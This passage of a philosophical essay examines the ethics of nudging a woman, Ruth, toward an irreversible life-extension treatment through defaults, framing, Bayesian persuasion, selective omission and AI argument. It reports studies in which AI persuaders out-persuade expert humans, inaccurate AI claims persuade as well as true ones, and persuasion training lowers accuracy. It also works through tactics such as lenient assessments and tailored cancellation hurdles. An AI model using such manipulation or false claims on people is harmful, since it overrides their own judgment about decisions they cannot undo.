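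Defaults may also have less effect when people have time to think. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) gave participants a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to a charity. The default affected people's choices when they decided quickly, in some experiments within two seconds, but had little or no effect when they took longer. A ten-cent donation matters far less than several decades of life, but White and colleagues also cite a study that is much closer to Ruth's case. In that study, parents decided whether their sons should have the HPV vaccine, and acceptance was 75 per cent under opt-in but 52 per cent under opt-out. People who have time to think about a medical decision may resent that someone has already made it for them.

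Researchers also worry about publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, though they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as these did.

Research on nudges in general has held up less well under this scrutiny. A large 2022 meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.43 across all kinds of nudge. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data and got 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, a group that includes defaults, their estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. It remained unclear whether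 the average effect in that group was above zero. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, have since reached a similarly negative conclusion about climate nudges.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections behind the near-zero average assume the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91 per cent of the estimates are positive, a bell curve centred near zero implies that researchers got many negative results and never published them. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. Replication Index puts the average effect at 0.37 among results in the expected direction, with an uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.60.

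That figure doesn't support the original claim, because leaving out the negative results makes an average of zero unlikely. The point about the bell curve is still a good one, and Maier and colleagues agree that some nudges may work even if the average one does not. A single number for "the effect of defaults" is therefore not much help in predicting what Ruth's letter would do, and looking closely at a particular setting is more useful.

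### Automatic enrolment in a savings plan

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, ran an experiment with one of the largest private firms in Afghanistan, which was introducing savings accounts linked to its employees' salaries. They randomly assigned 949 employees to accounts that saved either 5 per cent of their pay or nothing unless they changed the rate. Employees who started at 5 per cent were 40 percentage points more likely to contribute. In an earlier version of the paper, Callen, Blumenstock and Ghani calculated that the firm would have had to add 50 cents to every dollar saved to get the same effect from money alone.

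Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani then used further interventions to work out why the default had such a large effect, and concluded that the main causes were present bias and the mental effort of comparing savings plans. Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever happens today. An employee may think that changing his savings rate is well worth an hour's trouble and still put it off, because the hour falls today and the benefit comes later. The next day he has the same reason to put it off again. Employees like this stay on the default without having decided to accept it, and some have decided against it but haven't got round to changing it.

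The default also changed what employees thought about saving, and Blumenstock and colleagues found that it made them more likely to actively choose to save after the study ended. The employees may have tried saving and found that it suited them, which would help vindicate an offerer who uses defaults. But the default may also have shaped the attitudes by which they later judged it, in which case their approval is weaker evidence in its favor than it seems. The same doubt applies if Ruth is glad of the treatment ten years later.

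Automatic enrolment has a smaller effect in the long run than its early results suggest, partly because it brings forward decisions that people would have made anyway. In *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, participation among workers who had to opt in rose from about 25 per cent after one month to 80 per cent by the twentieth. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from over 100 American plans and a British panel, and found that the gains in saving were large after a year but modest after three. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, note that people often withdraw much of the money when they leave their employer. Across nine American plans, they estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by just 0.6 per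 cent of income.

Ruth can catch up later if inertia keeps her untreated at first, much as a worker can join a pension plan in his second year. But if inertia gets her treated, the effect won't fade, because she has no equivalent of a pension balance to withdraw.

### What the cost of opting out does

A default's effect depends heavily on how hard it is to leave, as a simple model shows. Suppose people value a good at amounts spread evenly from −50 to +50, so half want it and half would rather not have it. Leaving the default takes time and trouble equivalent to a loss of 10 for each person. If people have to opt in, only those who value the good at more than 10 will do so, and 40 per cent accept. If they have to opt out, only those who value it at less than −10 will do so, and 60 per cent accept. Switching from opt-in to opt-out changes the outcome for the 20 per cent of people whose preference,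 for or against, is too weak to justify the effort of acting on it.

If the cost rises to 40, 10 per cent accept under opt-in and 90 per cent under opt-out. For any cost *c* up to 50, acceptance is 50 − *c* per cent under opt-in and 50 + *c* per cent under opt-out.

| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance under opt-in | 40% | 10% |
| Acceptance under opt-out | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those accepting under opt-out who would rather not have the good | 1 in 6 | 4 in 9 |
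| Average loss per person | 4.5 | 12 |

The average loss includes both the trouble of switching and the loss to people who stay with an outcome they don't want. It is the same under either default, because the model has as many people against the good as for it. Under opt-in, though, acceptance is better evidence that someone wants the good. Everyone who accepts under opt-in wants it, but under opt-out, if the trouble of switching counts as a loss of 40, someone who values the good at −39 will accept it too.

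Suppose people undervalue the good, as a well-meaning offerer might claim, and it is really worth 20 more to everyone than they think. With a cost of 10, switching to opt-out then moves only people for whom the good is really worth between 10 and 30, and they all gain. With a cost of 40, it also moves people who think the good is worth between −40 and −20. They make up a fifth of the population, and they lose even after the extra 20 is counted. An easy way out protects people from a default that is wrong for them, and the offerer does not need to know who they are.

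Choukhmane estimates that leaving the default in a pension plan costs about $250. Earlier studies put the cost in the thousands, but Choukhmane explains that they overlooked how easily workers who don't contribute now can make up for it later. Even $250 is a lot for filling in a form, so the figure presumably includes the effort of thinking about pensions and the habit of putting it off.

If cancelling took only a phone call, then under the model a default would hardly affect a decision as large as Ruth's, because few people are so close to indifferent about several more decades of life that avoiding a call would decide the matter. That prediction fits the vaccine study better than the pension studies. But the offerer decides how much trouble cancelling is, and how much the default threatens Ruth's freedom depends largely on that decision. The offerer could let her cancel by replying to a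 text message, or only by calling a line that is open on weekday mornings and keeps her on hold. In both cases it could truthfully tell her that she is free to cancel.

### If some default is inevitable

The offerer needs some rule for people who don't reply to its letters, just as Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria director has to put the food in some order. Lichtenberg accepts a version of their inevitability argument, in which choosing a helpful influence is innocent because some influence is unavoidable. Lichtenberg adds that people who refuse to nudge may just be leaving the job to companies like PepsiCo, which put fizzy drinks at the front of the vending machine. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch disagree because they think that deliberately shaping someone's choice, unlike arranging the options by accident, imposes one person's will on another.

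Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, try to defend the argument against this objection. Their cafeteria manager, Carolyn, can predict fairly well what her customers will choose under any layout, including the one she inherited. Whatever she does, she chooses an outcome she foresaw, so leaving the food where it was would not make her any less responsible. Naïve Bill, by contrast, knows the effect of only one layout. If he tries it, his customers can complain, because he could have refrained from steering them. It is a little odd that customers have a better complaint against the beginner than against the expert. But Ivanković and Moles still hold Carolyn responsible for the direction in which she steers people.

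They seem right that doing nothing is no excuse for someone who knows what will follow. Miyata-Sturm (2019), in *Blameworthy bumping?*, goes further and argues that people can be to blame even for influence they didn't intend. A doctor who earns more from caesarean sections may unintentionally make them sound better than they are through her tone of voice. Likewise, if the offerer kept everyone on opt-in out of habit, and thousands of people who wanted the treatment never got round to asking for it, the offerer couldn't defend itself by saying it had left them alone.

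The offerer may still need to justify its choice of default. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a crowded subway car, a man deliberately bumps his rival out of the door. A defender of defaults could answer that the man meant to harm his rival, while the offerer means to help Ruth. But suppose the man sees an old woman hesitating at the stop for her doctor's surgery, and uses the crush to bump her onto the platform because he thinks she ought to go. Even though she can step back on, he owes her an explanation beyond the fact that the car was crowded.

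The man who shoved the woman could have stood still, but an offerer must have some rule for unanswered letters. The offerer is more like a passenger whom a crowd forces to lean one way or the other. If he leans toward the door he thinks the woman needs, she has little to complain about, but she can complain if he pushes harder than the crowd makes him. Making it hard to opt out, such as with a long wait on the cancellation line, is like that extra push because the offerer could avoid it. The need for some default can therefore justify choosing one outcome over another, but it can't justify making the default hard to leave.

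People often defend nudges by saying that they only replace one influence with another of a similar kind. *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* gives another reason not to rely on this defence too heavily. Douglas argues that if it shows ordinary nudges are harmless, it shows the same of a neurochemical intervention that seems clearly wrong.

The offerer could also pick defaults at random, so that nobody intends any particular one. Ivanković and Moles concede that this is sometimes possible but think it is usually a bad idea. A random cafeteria layout might give the most prominent spot to iron-enriched food, which is dangerous for customers with a condition that makes iron build up in the body. A manager who rules out the dangerous layouts is again designing the layout deliberately. Setting Ruth's default by coin toss would only mean that nobody had thought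 about her case.

### Defaults as recommendations

Neil Levy offers a quite different defense of nudges in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. He argues that our quick, automatic responses are a kind of reasoning too, because they usually respond sensibly to information. He therefore rejects the usual assumption, shared by both sides of the debate, that a default works on an irrational part of the mind. There is evidence that people take a default as an implicit recommendation, and it is often reasonable to follow a recommendation from someone who knows more than you do. On this view, the offerer gives Ruth a reason to have the treatment by booking it for her, and doesn't bypass her reasoning.

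Some of the evidence supports him. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects where defaults looked more like endorsements, and they cite a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them. That is how people should respond to advice. If all defaults worked like this, they would track reasons fairly well, since a reliable source is more likely to recommend something when there are good reasons to choose it.

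But advice can't be the whole explanation. In Afghanistan the main causes were procrastination and the effort of thinking, and neither is a response to an apparent recommendation from the firm. In White and colleagues' experiments, the default lost nearly all its influence when people took longer to decide. It is hard to see why advice would do that unless those people had much better information.

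The offerer could separate the two effects by writing "we recommend this treatment" on a form that Ruth has to answer yes or no. If that led to as many acceptances as the default, Levy's explanation would be enough. If the default led to more, the extra acceptances would come from something other than the recommendation, and his defence wouldn't cover them.

It also matters whom the recommendation is for. If the offerer books the treatment for everyone over 65, Ruth has evidence that it suits most people over 65, but very little that it suits someone who thinks seventy-odd years is enough. Levy accepts that nudges, like arguments, can mislead when the information they convey is wrong. If the offerer booked the treatment for Ruth because bookings raise acceptance, and not because it had concluded that she should have it, it would be giving her false advice. Even sound advice is better given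 openly, because Ruth can then ask what it is based on.

### When the offerer knows who will do nothing

Carolyn can predict only the overall pattern of her customers' choices. Ivanković and Moles compare her to a casino designer, who knows that most gamblers will leave with less money but not whether a particular one will pull the lever. A much better predictor might know exactly what Ruth will do with her letter. Researchers can already identify some of the traits involved. *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?* links pension records to a survey and finds that present bias is the most important behavioural trait under automatic enrolment, while financial literacy is important when people have to opt in.

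In the model, an offerer that knew how much each person valued the good could give each person the default that matches what she wants. Half would then accept, nobody would have to switch, and the average loss would fall to zero. If the offerer instead wanted as many acceptances as possible, choosing the default person by person wouldn't help, because an opt-out default for everyone already gets 60 per cent when the cost is 10.

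The offerer could get everyone to accept by setting the difficulty of cancelling separately for each person. If Ruth values the treatment at −30, the offerer only has to make cancelling worth −31 to her, perhaps by sending the letter in a week when she is busy looking after her granddaughter. When cancelling is equally hard for everyone, people who dislike the good enough can still cancel, so their refusals are evidence of whether it suits them. An offerer that tailors the difficulty to each person just responds to stronger dislike by making cancelling harder.

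### Silence as consent

If a friend texts that he will pick you up at seven unless he hears from you, he can reasonably take your silence as a yes. He knows you read his messages, you know how he will interpret silence, replying takes a few seconds, and a mistake would only waste a short drive. Ruth's silence is much harder to interpret. She may never have opened the letter, or she may have spent three weeks putting off the call. In the model, with a cost of 40, four in nine people who accepted under opt-out didn't want the good, and an offerer that looked only at acceptance couldn't tell them from the rest.

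Mistakes are also less serious in the usual examples of silent acceptance. Under opt-out organ donation, surgeons act only after the donor has died, and an employee who notices a pension deduction on his payslip can stop the next one. Ruth can't undo her treatment once she has had it. If inertia leaves her untreated, she can still say yes next month, although at 70 she can't put it off indefinitely. This is a reason to favour opt-in for her treatment even if opt-out is better for pensions.

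If the nurse arrives and treats Ruth because nobody has cancelled, she is treating someone who never agreed to it. If she instead explains the treatment, asks Ruth whether she wants it and leaves if the answer is no, the default has only arranged a conversation, and Ruth's consent depends on what she says then. Ruth may still find it harder to turn away a nurse who has crossed town than to ignore a letter.

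## Framing and the selection of true information

When the nurse explains the treatment to Ruth, she has to choose whether to say that ninety people in a hundred gain decades or that ten gain nothing. The best-known evidence that such choices matter comes from an experiment about a more frightening decision.

### Surgery or radiation

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choosing between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many patients would survive each treatment, and others read how many would die.

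| Of 100 people treated | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment / one year / five years | 90 / 68 / 34 | 100 / 77 / 22 |
| Dead after treatment / one year / five years | 10 / 32 / 66 | 0 / 23 / 78 |

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports a study in which people chose between surgery, which had a higher immediate risk of death, and radiation, which had a lower five-year survival rate. Radiation was chosen by 18 per cent of those who read the outcomes as survival figures and 44 per cent of those who read them as mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. Tversky and Kahneman explain that radiation's advantage seems larger when it is described as cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 per cent to zero than when it is described as raising the chance of survival from 90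 per cent to 100.

They regard this as a failure of rationality, because a choice shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a person happens to read. That may be too harsh where the speaker's choice of words is itself informative, as Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, much as a default can act as a recommendation. But it is hard to defend what people did in another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

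- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000

The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73 per cent of people. Combined, these choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3 per cent chose, gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, so it is better whatever happens. When people saw the totals, they always picked the better pair. An offerer that divided its offer in the right way might therefore get people to accept something they would reject if they saw the whole. It could also help them by adding up the parts.

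### What later studies found

In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) repeated the lung cancer experiment with 150 Italian students and found a larger effect. Among students who read the survival figures, 81 per cent chose surgery, compared with only 20 per cent of those who read the mortality figures. The overall figures in the original study were 75 and 58 per cent. But many of the students who read the mortality figures had misunderstood them. The 32 deaths by one year include the 10 during surgery, and the 66 by five years include those 32, but some students added all three numbers and got 108 deaths among 100 patients.

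Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the mortality figures so that nobody could count a death twice. Participants read that 10 people die during surgery, 22 more by the end of the first year and 34 more by the end of the fifth. Of these participants, 71 per cent chose surgery, compared with 73 per cent of those who read about survivors. A further experiment with 430 people used only mortality figures. When the figures were cumulative, 17 per cent chose surgery, compared with 69 per cent when each number counted only new deaths. About half of those who read the cumulative figures thought the numbers were wrong.

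This is a serious problem for the usual reading of the experiment, since it suggests that much of the effect came from bad arithmetic rather than the emotional weight of the word "die". But bad arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, gave Chinese medical students a similar choice in which the mortality version was hard to miscalculate, because it stated that 10 of the 50 people who survived surgery would die within five years. The wording still mattered to students who were advising a patient, but it made no significant difference to those who imagined that they were the patient. If that holds more widely, Ruth may be less susceptible to the nurse's wording than the relatives she asks for advice.

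*Describing treatment effects to patients*, a systematic review, found that people were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival instead of mortality. The evidence was less convincing in the better studies and in studies of real decisions, so one shouldn't expect a change of wording to persuade someone who has thought hard about her answer. But these studies gave everyone in a group the same wording. An offerer that could predict which description would persuade each person might do considerably better than the average, especially with people who were nearly undecided.

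### Giving both figures

The nurse could try to reduce the effect of framing by giving Ruth both figures, but she would still have to put one first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, Gamliel and Kreiner (2013) tested whether the order matters by asking people at an Israeli train station whether they would recommend a driving instructor. Some read that 85 per cent of his students passed first time, and others that 15 per cent failed. The two groups' ratings differed by 0.62 standard deviations. Among people who read both figures, ratings still differed by 0.52 standard deviations depending on which figure came first.

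In a further experiment, Gamliel and Kreiner mentioned both passing and failing in the text and added a pie chart showing both shares in strong colours. The effect disappeared, but with fewer than forty people in each group, they could easily have missed a small one. Kreiner and Gamliel (2015) are more optimistic about giving both figures, reporting in *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin* that it can reduce the bias.

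Giving people both survival and mortality figures may not reveal their true preference, even if the order of the figures made no difference, because some people may not have a settled preference. In Mazur and Hickam's *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians* (1990), patients who saw both figures chose as other patients had when they saw mortality alone. When Mazur and Hickam gave figures for six points in time instead of three, the patients chose as if they had seen only survival. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both also chose much like those who saw survival alone.

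The nurse should still give Ruth both figures, because they let Ruth check her own answer. If she says yes to "ninety gain decades" but hesitates at "ten gain nothing", she and the offerer both learn that she isn't sure. An offerer that wanted only her acceptance would give her just the first figure.

### An honest test designed to get a yes

Choosing which true facts Ruth gets can influence her far more than rewording the same facts. For example, accurate nutrition labels might lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste, simply because the labels don't mention taste.

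In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much someone can gain by controlling information without lying. In their example, a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while a prosecutor wants a conviction either way. Both initially think the defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but he must report the result honestly. The judge knows how he investigated and reasons perfectly about the result. He can still get her to convict 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty.

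The offerer could do the same to Ruth. Say she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the extra years would be good for her by her own standards, and the offerer agrees. She will accept if the chance is at least 50 per cent. The offerer proposes an assessment that compares her outlook with that of people who have already had the treatment. The offerer tells her how the assessment works and promises to report the result whatever it is.

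It designs the assessment so that the result is always "good" for people whom the treatment suits, and also "good" for three in seven of those it doesn't suit. Among 100 people in Ruth's position, the numbers work out as follows:

1. The treatment is good for 30 people and not good for 70.
2. All 30 of the people it suits get the result "good".
3. Three-sevenths of the other 70 get "good" too, which is another 30 people.
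4. So 60 people get "good", and the treatment suits exactly half of them.
5. The remaining 40 get "not good", and the treatment suits none of them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for Ruth. If her result is "good", the probability that the treatment suits her is

(0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

That is just enough for her to accept, so 60 per cent of people like her will accept. If she needed slightly more than 50 per cent, the offerer could give a false "good" slightly less often and lose very few acceptances.

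No other honest design would produce a higher acceptance rate. Ruth's beliefs after the assessment, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the 30 per cent she started with. If she accepts with probability *a*, and is at least 50 per cent confident whenever she accepts, then 0.5 × *a* can't be more than 0.3, so *a* can't be more than 0.6. An accurate assessment falls short of this limit because it makes 30 people certain that the treatment suits them, when 50 per cent confidence is enough for them to accept. The lenient assessment gets its extra acceptances by giving the same favourable result to 30 others whom the treatment doesn't suit.

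| Out of 100 people | No assessment | Accurate assessment | Lenient assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, and it is good for them | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Accept, and it is not | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Refuse, though it would be good | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse, and it would not be | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Choose correctly | 70 | 100 | 70 |

The lenient assessment leads to no more correct choices than having no assessment. Because Ruth accepts at 50 per cent, she must consider a mistaken yes exactly as bad as a mistaken no, so on average the assessment doesn't benefit her, even though every result was honest and she interpreted hers perfectly.

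Whether the lenient design helps the offerer depends on what the offerer wants. The design raises acceptances from 30 per cent to 60, and the additional acceptances are all mistakes by Ruth's standards. If the offerer wants Ruth to accept only when the treatment is good by those standards, it should prefer the accurate assessment, as she would. If it believes that accepting is always best, whatever her standards, it will prefer the lenient design. It will also prefer the lenient design if it sees even a small net benefit in giving decades to people who would rather not have them.

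The offerer may be unselfish and still be in the prosecutor's position. It could sincerely think that a longer life is good for everyone and that people who disagree are confused. Its honesty would then give Ruth little protection, because its disagreement with her would affect which questions it asked and where it set the pass mark. Under the test of tracking reasons, the assessment fails in three of every seven cases where Ruth should refuse.

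The offerer could also adjust the assessment to each person. The highest acceptance rate it can achieve is the person's starting probability divided by the probability they require, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. If the required probability is 50 per cent, someone who starts at 45 per cent would accept at most nine times in ten, and someone who starts at 10 per cent at most one time in five. People who start at 50 per cent or above would accept without any assessment, so an offerer that cared only about acceptance might well tell them nothing more.

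Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, present Bayesian persuasion as a formal model of nudging, in which a choice architect changes someone's beliefs without changing her options or their value to her. The model requires the architect to commit to a method of revealing information before seeing the facts. It also requires the recipient to know that method, which is unrealistic for most conversations. Frey and Ethayarajh note that the exact calculations become intractable for free-form text.

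Relaxing these assumptions would probably make things worse for Ruth. If she didn't know how lenient the pass mark was, she might take "good" to mean that the treatment almost certainly suited her. The offerer could then lower the pass mark further and get more than 60 per cent of people to accept. If the offerer could also choose which results to report, it could run several assessments and mention only the encouraging ones. Ruth would be safe from this only if she knew how many assessments it had run and assumed that any it didn't report were discouraging.

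### Leaving out what might mislead her

An offerer can also use selection in an ordinary conversation. Suppose many treated people grieve for a long time as they outlive friends who refused the treatment. The offerer knows this, and that most of them recover and are glad to be alive. It expects Ruth to give this too much weight, so it doesn't mention the grief. Everything it does tell her is true, and its arguments are sound.

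Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation. The offerer is trying to persuade Ruth of something it sincerely and reasonably believes. It deliberately leaves out a true fact that she might count as important evidence against that belief, because it fears the fact would mislead her. She has no compelling reason to expect the omission. In Breakey's example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion, and Anna avoids mentioning some facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

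Breakey thinks this usually wrongs the listener, partly because she hasn't consented to it. Persuaders tend to present themselves as frank and well informed because that makes their case more convincing. Ruth agreed to hear what the offerer thought she should know, and she would naturally expect that to include anything it knew she would find relevant. The omission works only if she doesn't find out about it.

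Leaving out the grief also fails to respect her as someone who can reason. The offerer decides for her how much the grief matters and arranges the conversation so that she never considers the question. Her new belief is also fragile, because she may abandon it and stop trusting the offerer when a treated friend tells her about the grief. If the treatment is irreversible, she may find out too late to undo it and be left with resentment.

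Breakey argues that the proper role of a person's reasoning is to run her own life, and that being cleverer than her doesn't entitle anyone to take over that role. This seems the most important of Breakey's arguments here because it doesn't depend on who reasons better, and Ruth's offerer may well weigh the evidence better than she does.

### Every speaker has to leave something out

A defender of the offerer could reply that no speaker can mention everything. The nurse can't describe every study of treated people in half an hour, and a good summary would help Ruth more than a list of every relevant fact. Anything the nurse leaves out might have changed Ruth's mind.

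Breakey accepts much of this. A speaker isn't guilty of rational manipulation if she uses limited time for the points she considers strongest, or leaves out a distraction just to keep the discussion useful. Her reason for leaving something out is what matters. A nurse who doesn't mention the grief because she has run out of time can bring it up at the next visit, but more time won't help if she is avoiding it because Ruth might then refuse. Breakey also points out that limited time is a weaker excuse in long or repeated conversations, and that hiding a fact in the small print to suppress it counts as leaving it out.

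An AI system that can talk to Ruth for as long as she likes can hardly use lack of time as an excuse for leaving facts out. But her own time and attention are limited, and it could hide the grief among more true claims than she could check. A reasonable rule would be to choose facts by how much they are likely to matter to her, given what she cares about, whether or not they favour the treatment. One test of whether the offerer is following this rule is whether it would have left out an equally important fact in favour of the treatment. If it would have included that fact, lack of space doesn't explain why it left out the grief.

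Omission is also less troubling when people expect it. People know that a salesperson will praise the product, and judges tell jurors that the rules keep some evidence from them. The offerer could tell Ruth that it will give only the case for the treatment, and she could look for the case against it elsewhere. That wouldn't be rational manipulation by Breakey's definition. But it would be a poor arrangement if nobody else could argue the other side nearly as well.

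A doctor's role is more ambiguous. A patient may expect her doctor to concentrate on the medical evidence, but he also needs her informed consent, so she may expect to hear about anything he thinks would matter to her. The offerer is in a similar position because it wants Ruth to accept and is also her main source of information about the offer. Unless it has made clear that it is speaking only as an advocate, she can reasonably expect it to tell her about the grief.

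The strongest case for withholding information is one where the truth would mislead. Breakey discusses the philosopher Stephen John's argument that climate scientists may have good reason to conceal some of how they work. John argues that most people have an idealised picture of science, so learning about normal practices, such as excluding some data, may lead them to wrongly doubt that the planet is warming. Breakey replies that concealment treats people's beliefs as instruments, and that keeping people ignorant can reinforce the misunderstanding that caused the problem. But Breakey allows that rare, urgent cases with very high stakes might justify rational manipulation.

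The stakes are high for Ruth, but she has time to think, and an offerer far more persuasive than any human has less excuse than John's scientists for keeping quiet. It can tell her about the grief and then explain, better than any doctor could, why it thinks most people come through it. If the grief still matters a great deal to her after that, she probably understands the evidence and may mind outliving her friends more than the offerer expected. That is a reason to doubt that the treatment is good for her.

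## Argument from a far more persuasive agent

Suppose the offerer tells Ruth about the grief, along with everything else she might want to know, and then argues with her. Argument is usually the least suspect way to change people's minds, because it gives them reasons they can examine and reject. But people who argue are normally about equally skilled, and Ruth would be facing something that argues better than anyone she has ever met. Whether she could still examine its reasons properly is partly a question of fact, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on it.

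### AI against expert humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people and AI systems tried to influence a stranger by text. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 recipients. In the first three, recipients rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. Nobody told the recipients whether their partner was a person or a machine.

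The researchers sought out strong human persuaders. They held a four-round tournament to find the best among 1,154 ordinary people and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals everyone would argue about, each did about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who typically had about 10,000 conversations of this kind behind them.

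| Persuader | Average shift toward the proposal, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI average. Among recipients who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. That is a large advantage, but about half of the opponents remained unconvinced, so these systems are far from being able to talk almost anyone out of a refusal.

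Of the debaters, 43 came back for coaching and spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation but gained only about one point in persuasiveness, which could easily have been chance.

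Slowing the AI down made a much bigger difference. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds to write, while the AI systems had produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

In the fourth experiment, recipients talked either to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Linch thinks the researchers oversell this result, since people may decide differently about fractions of a pound than about real donations.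 This objection seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a decision about several decades of life.

Most of the influence also wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 recipients from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When recipients from the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. Such fading would protect Ruth if she had to keep agreeing, as a monthly donor does, but not if she accepted an irreversible treatment on the afternoon of the conversation.

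### Does a flood of claims engage reason or overwhelm it?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems were more persuasive because they packed more information into each conversation. An unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims, while an AI held to human speed and length made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and humans. This analysis rests on only 13 averages, and other factors may vary with the number of claims, but the experiment that slowed the AI down is consistent with their explanation.

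One could take this as good news, because the persuaders mostly succeeded by giving people information about the issue rather than by flattering or frightening them. Slowing the AI down lowered recipients' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

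There is similar evidence from believers in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 of them discuss their theories with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence tailored to each person. Participants' belief in the theories fell by about 20 per cent. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs resist counterevidence because they serve psychological needs, but Costello and colleagues suggest that earlier counterevidence may just not have been good enough.

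False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims did. Recipients who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite more recent work by Costello and others in which AI talked people *into* conspiracy beliefs.

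An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of their claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy. An offerer trained only to win acceptances might therefore start making false claims without anyone intending it.

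Nobody yet knows why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little weight, as evidence should. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. The first two would engage Ruth's reason, while the third would be closer to impressing her with the number of claims.

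The AI's effect faded more slowly than the humans', which counts a little against the third explanation, because opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster. The AI systems kept 14 per cent of their original effect and the humans kept 5 per cent, but both remaining effects were so small that the comparison is rough.

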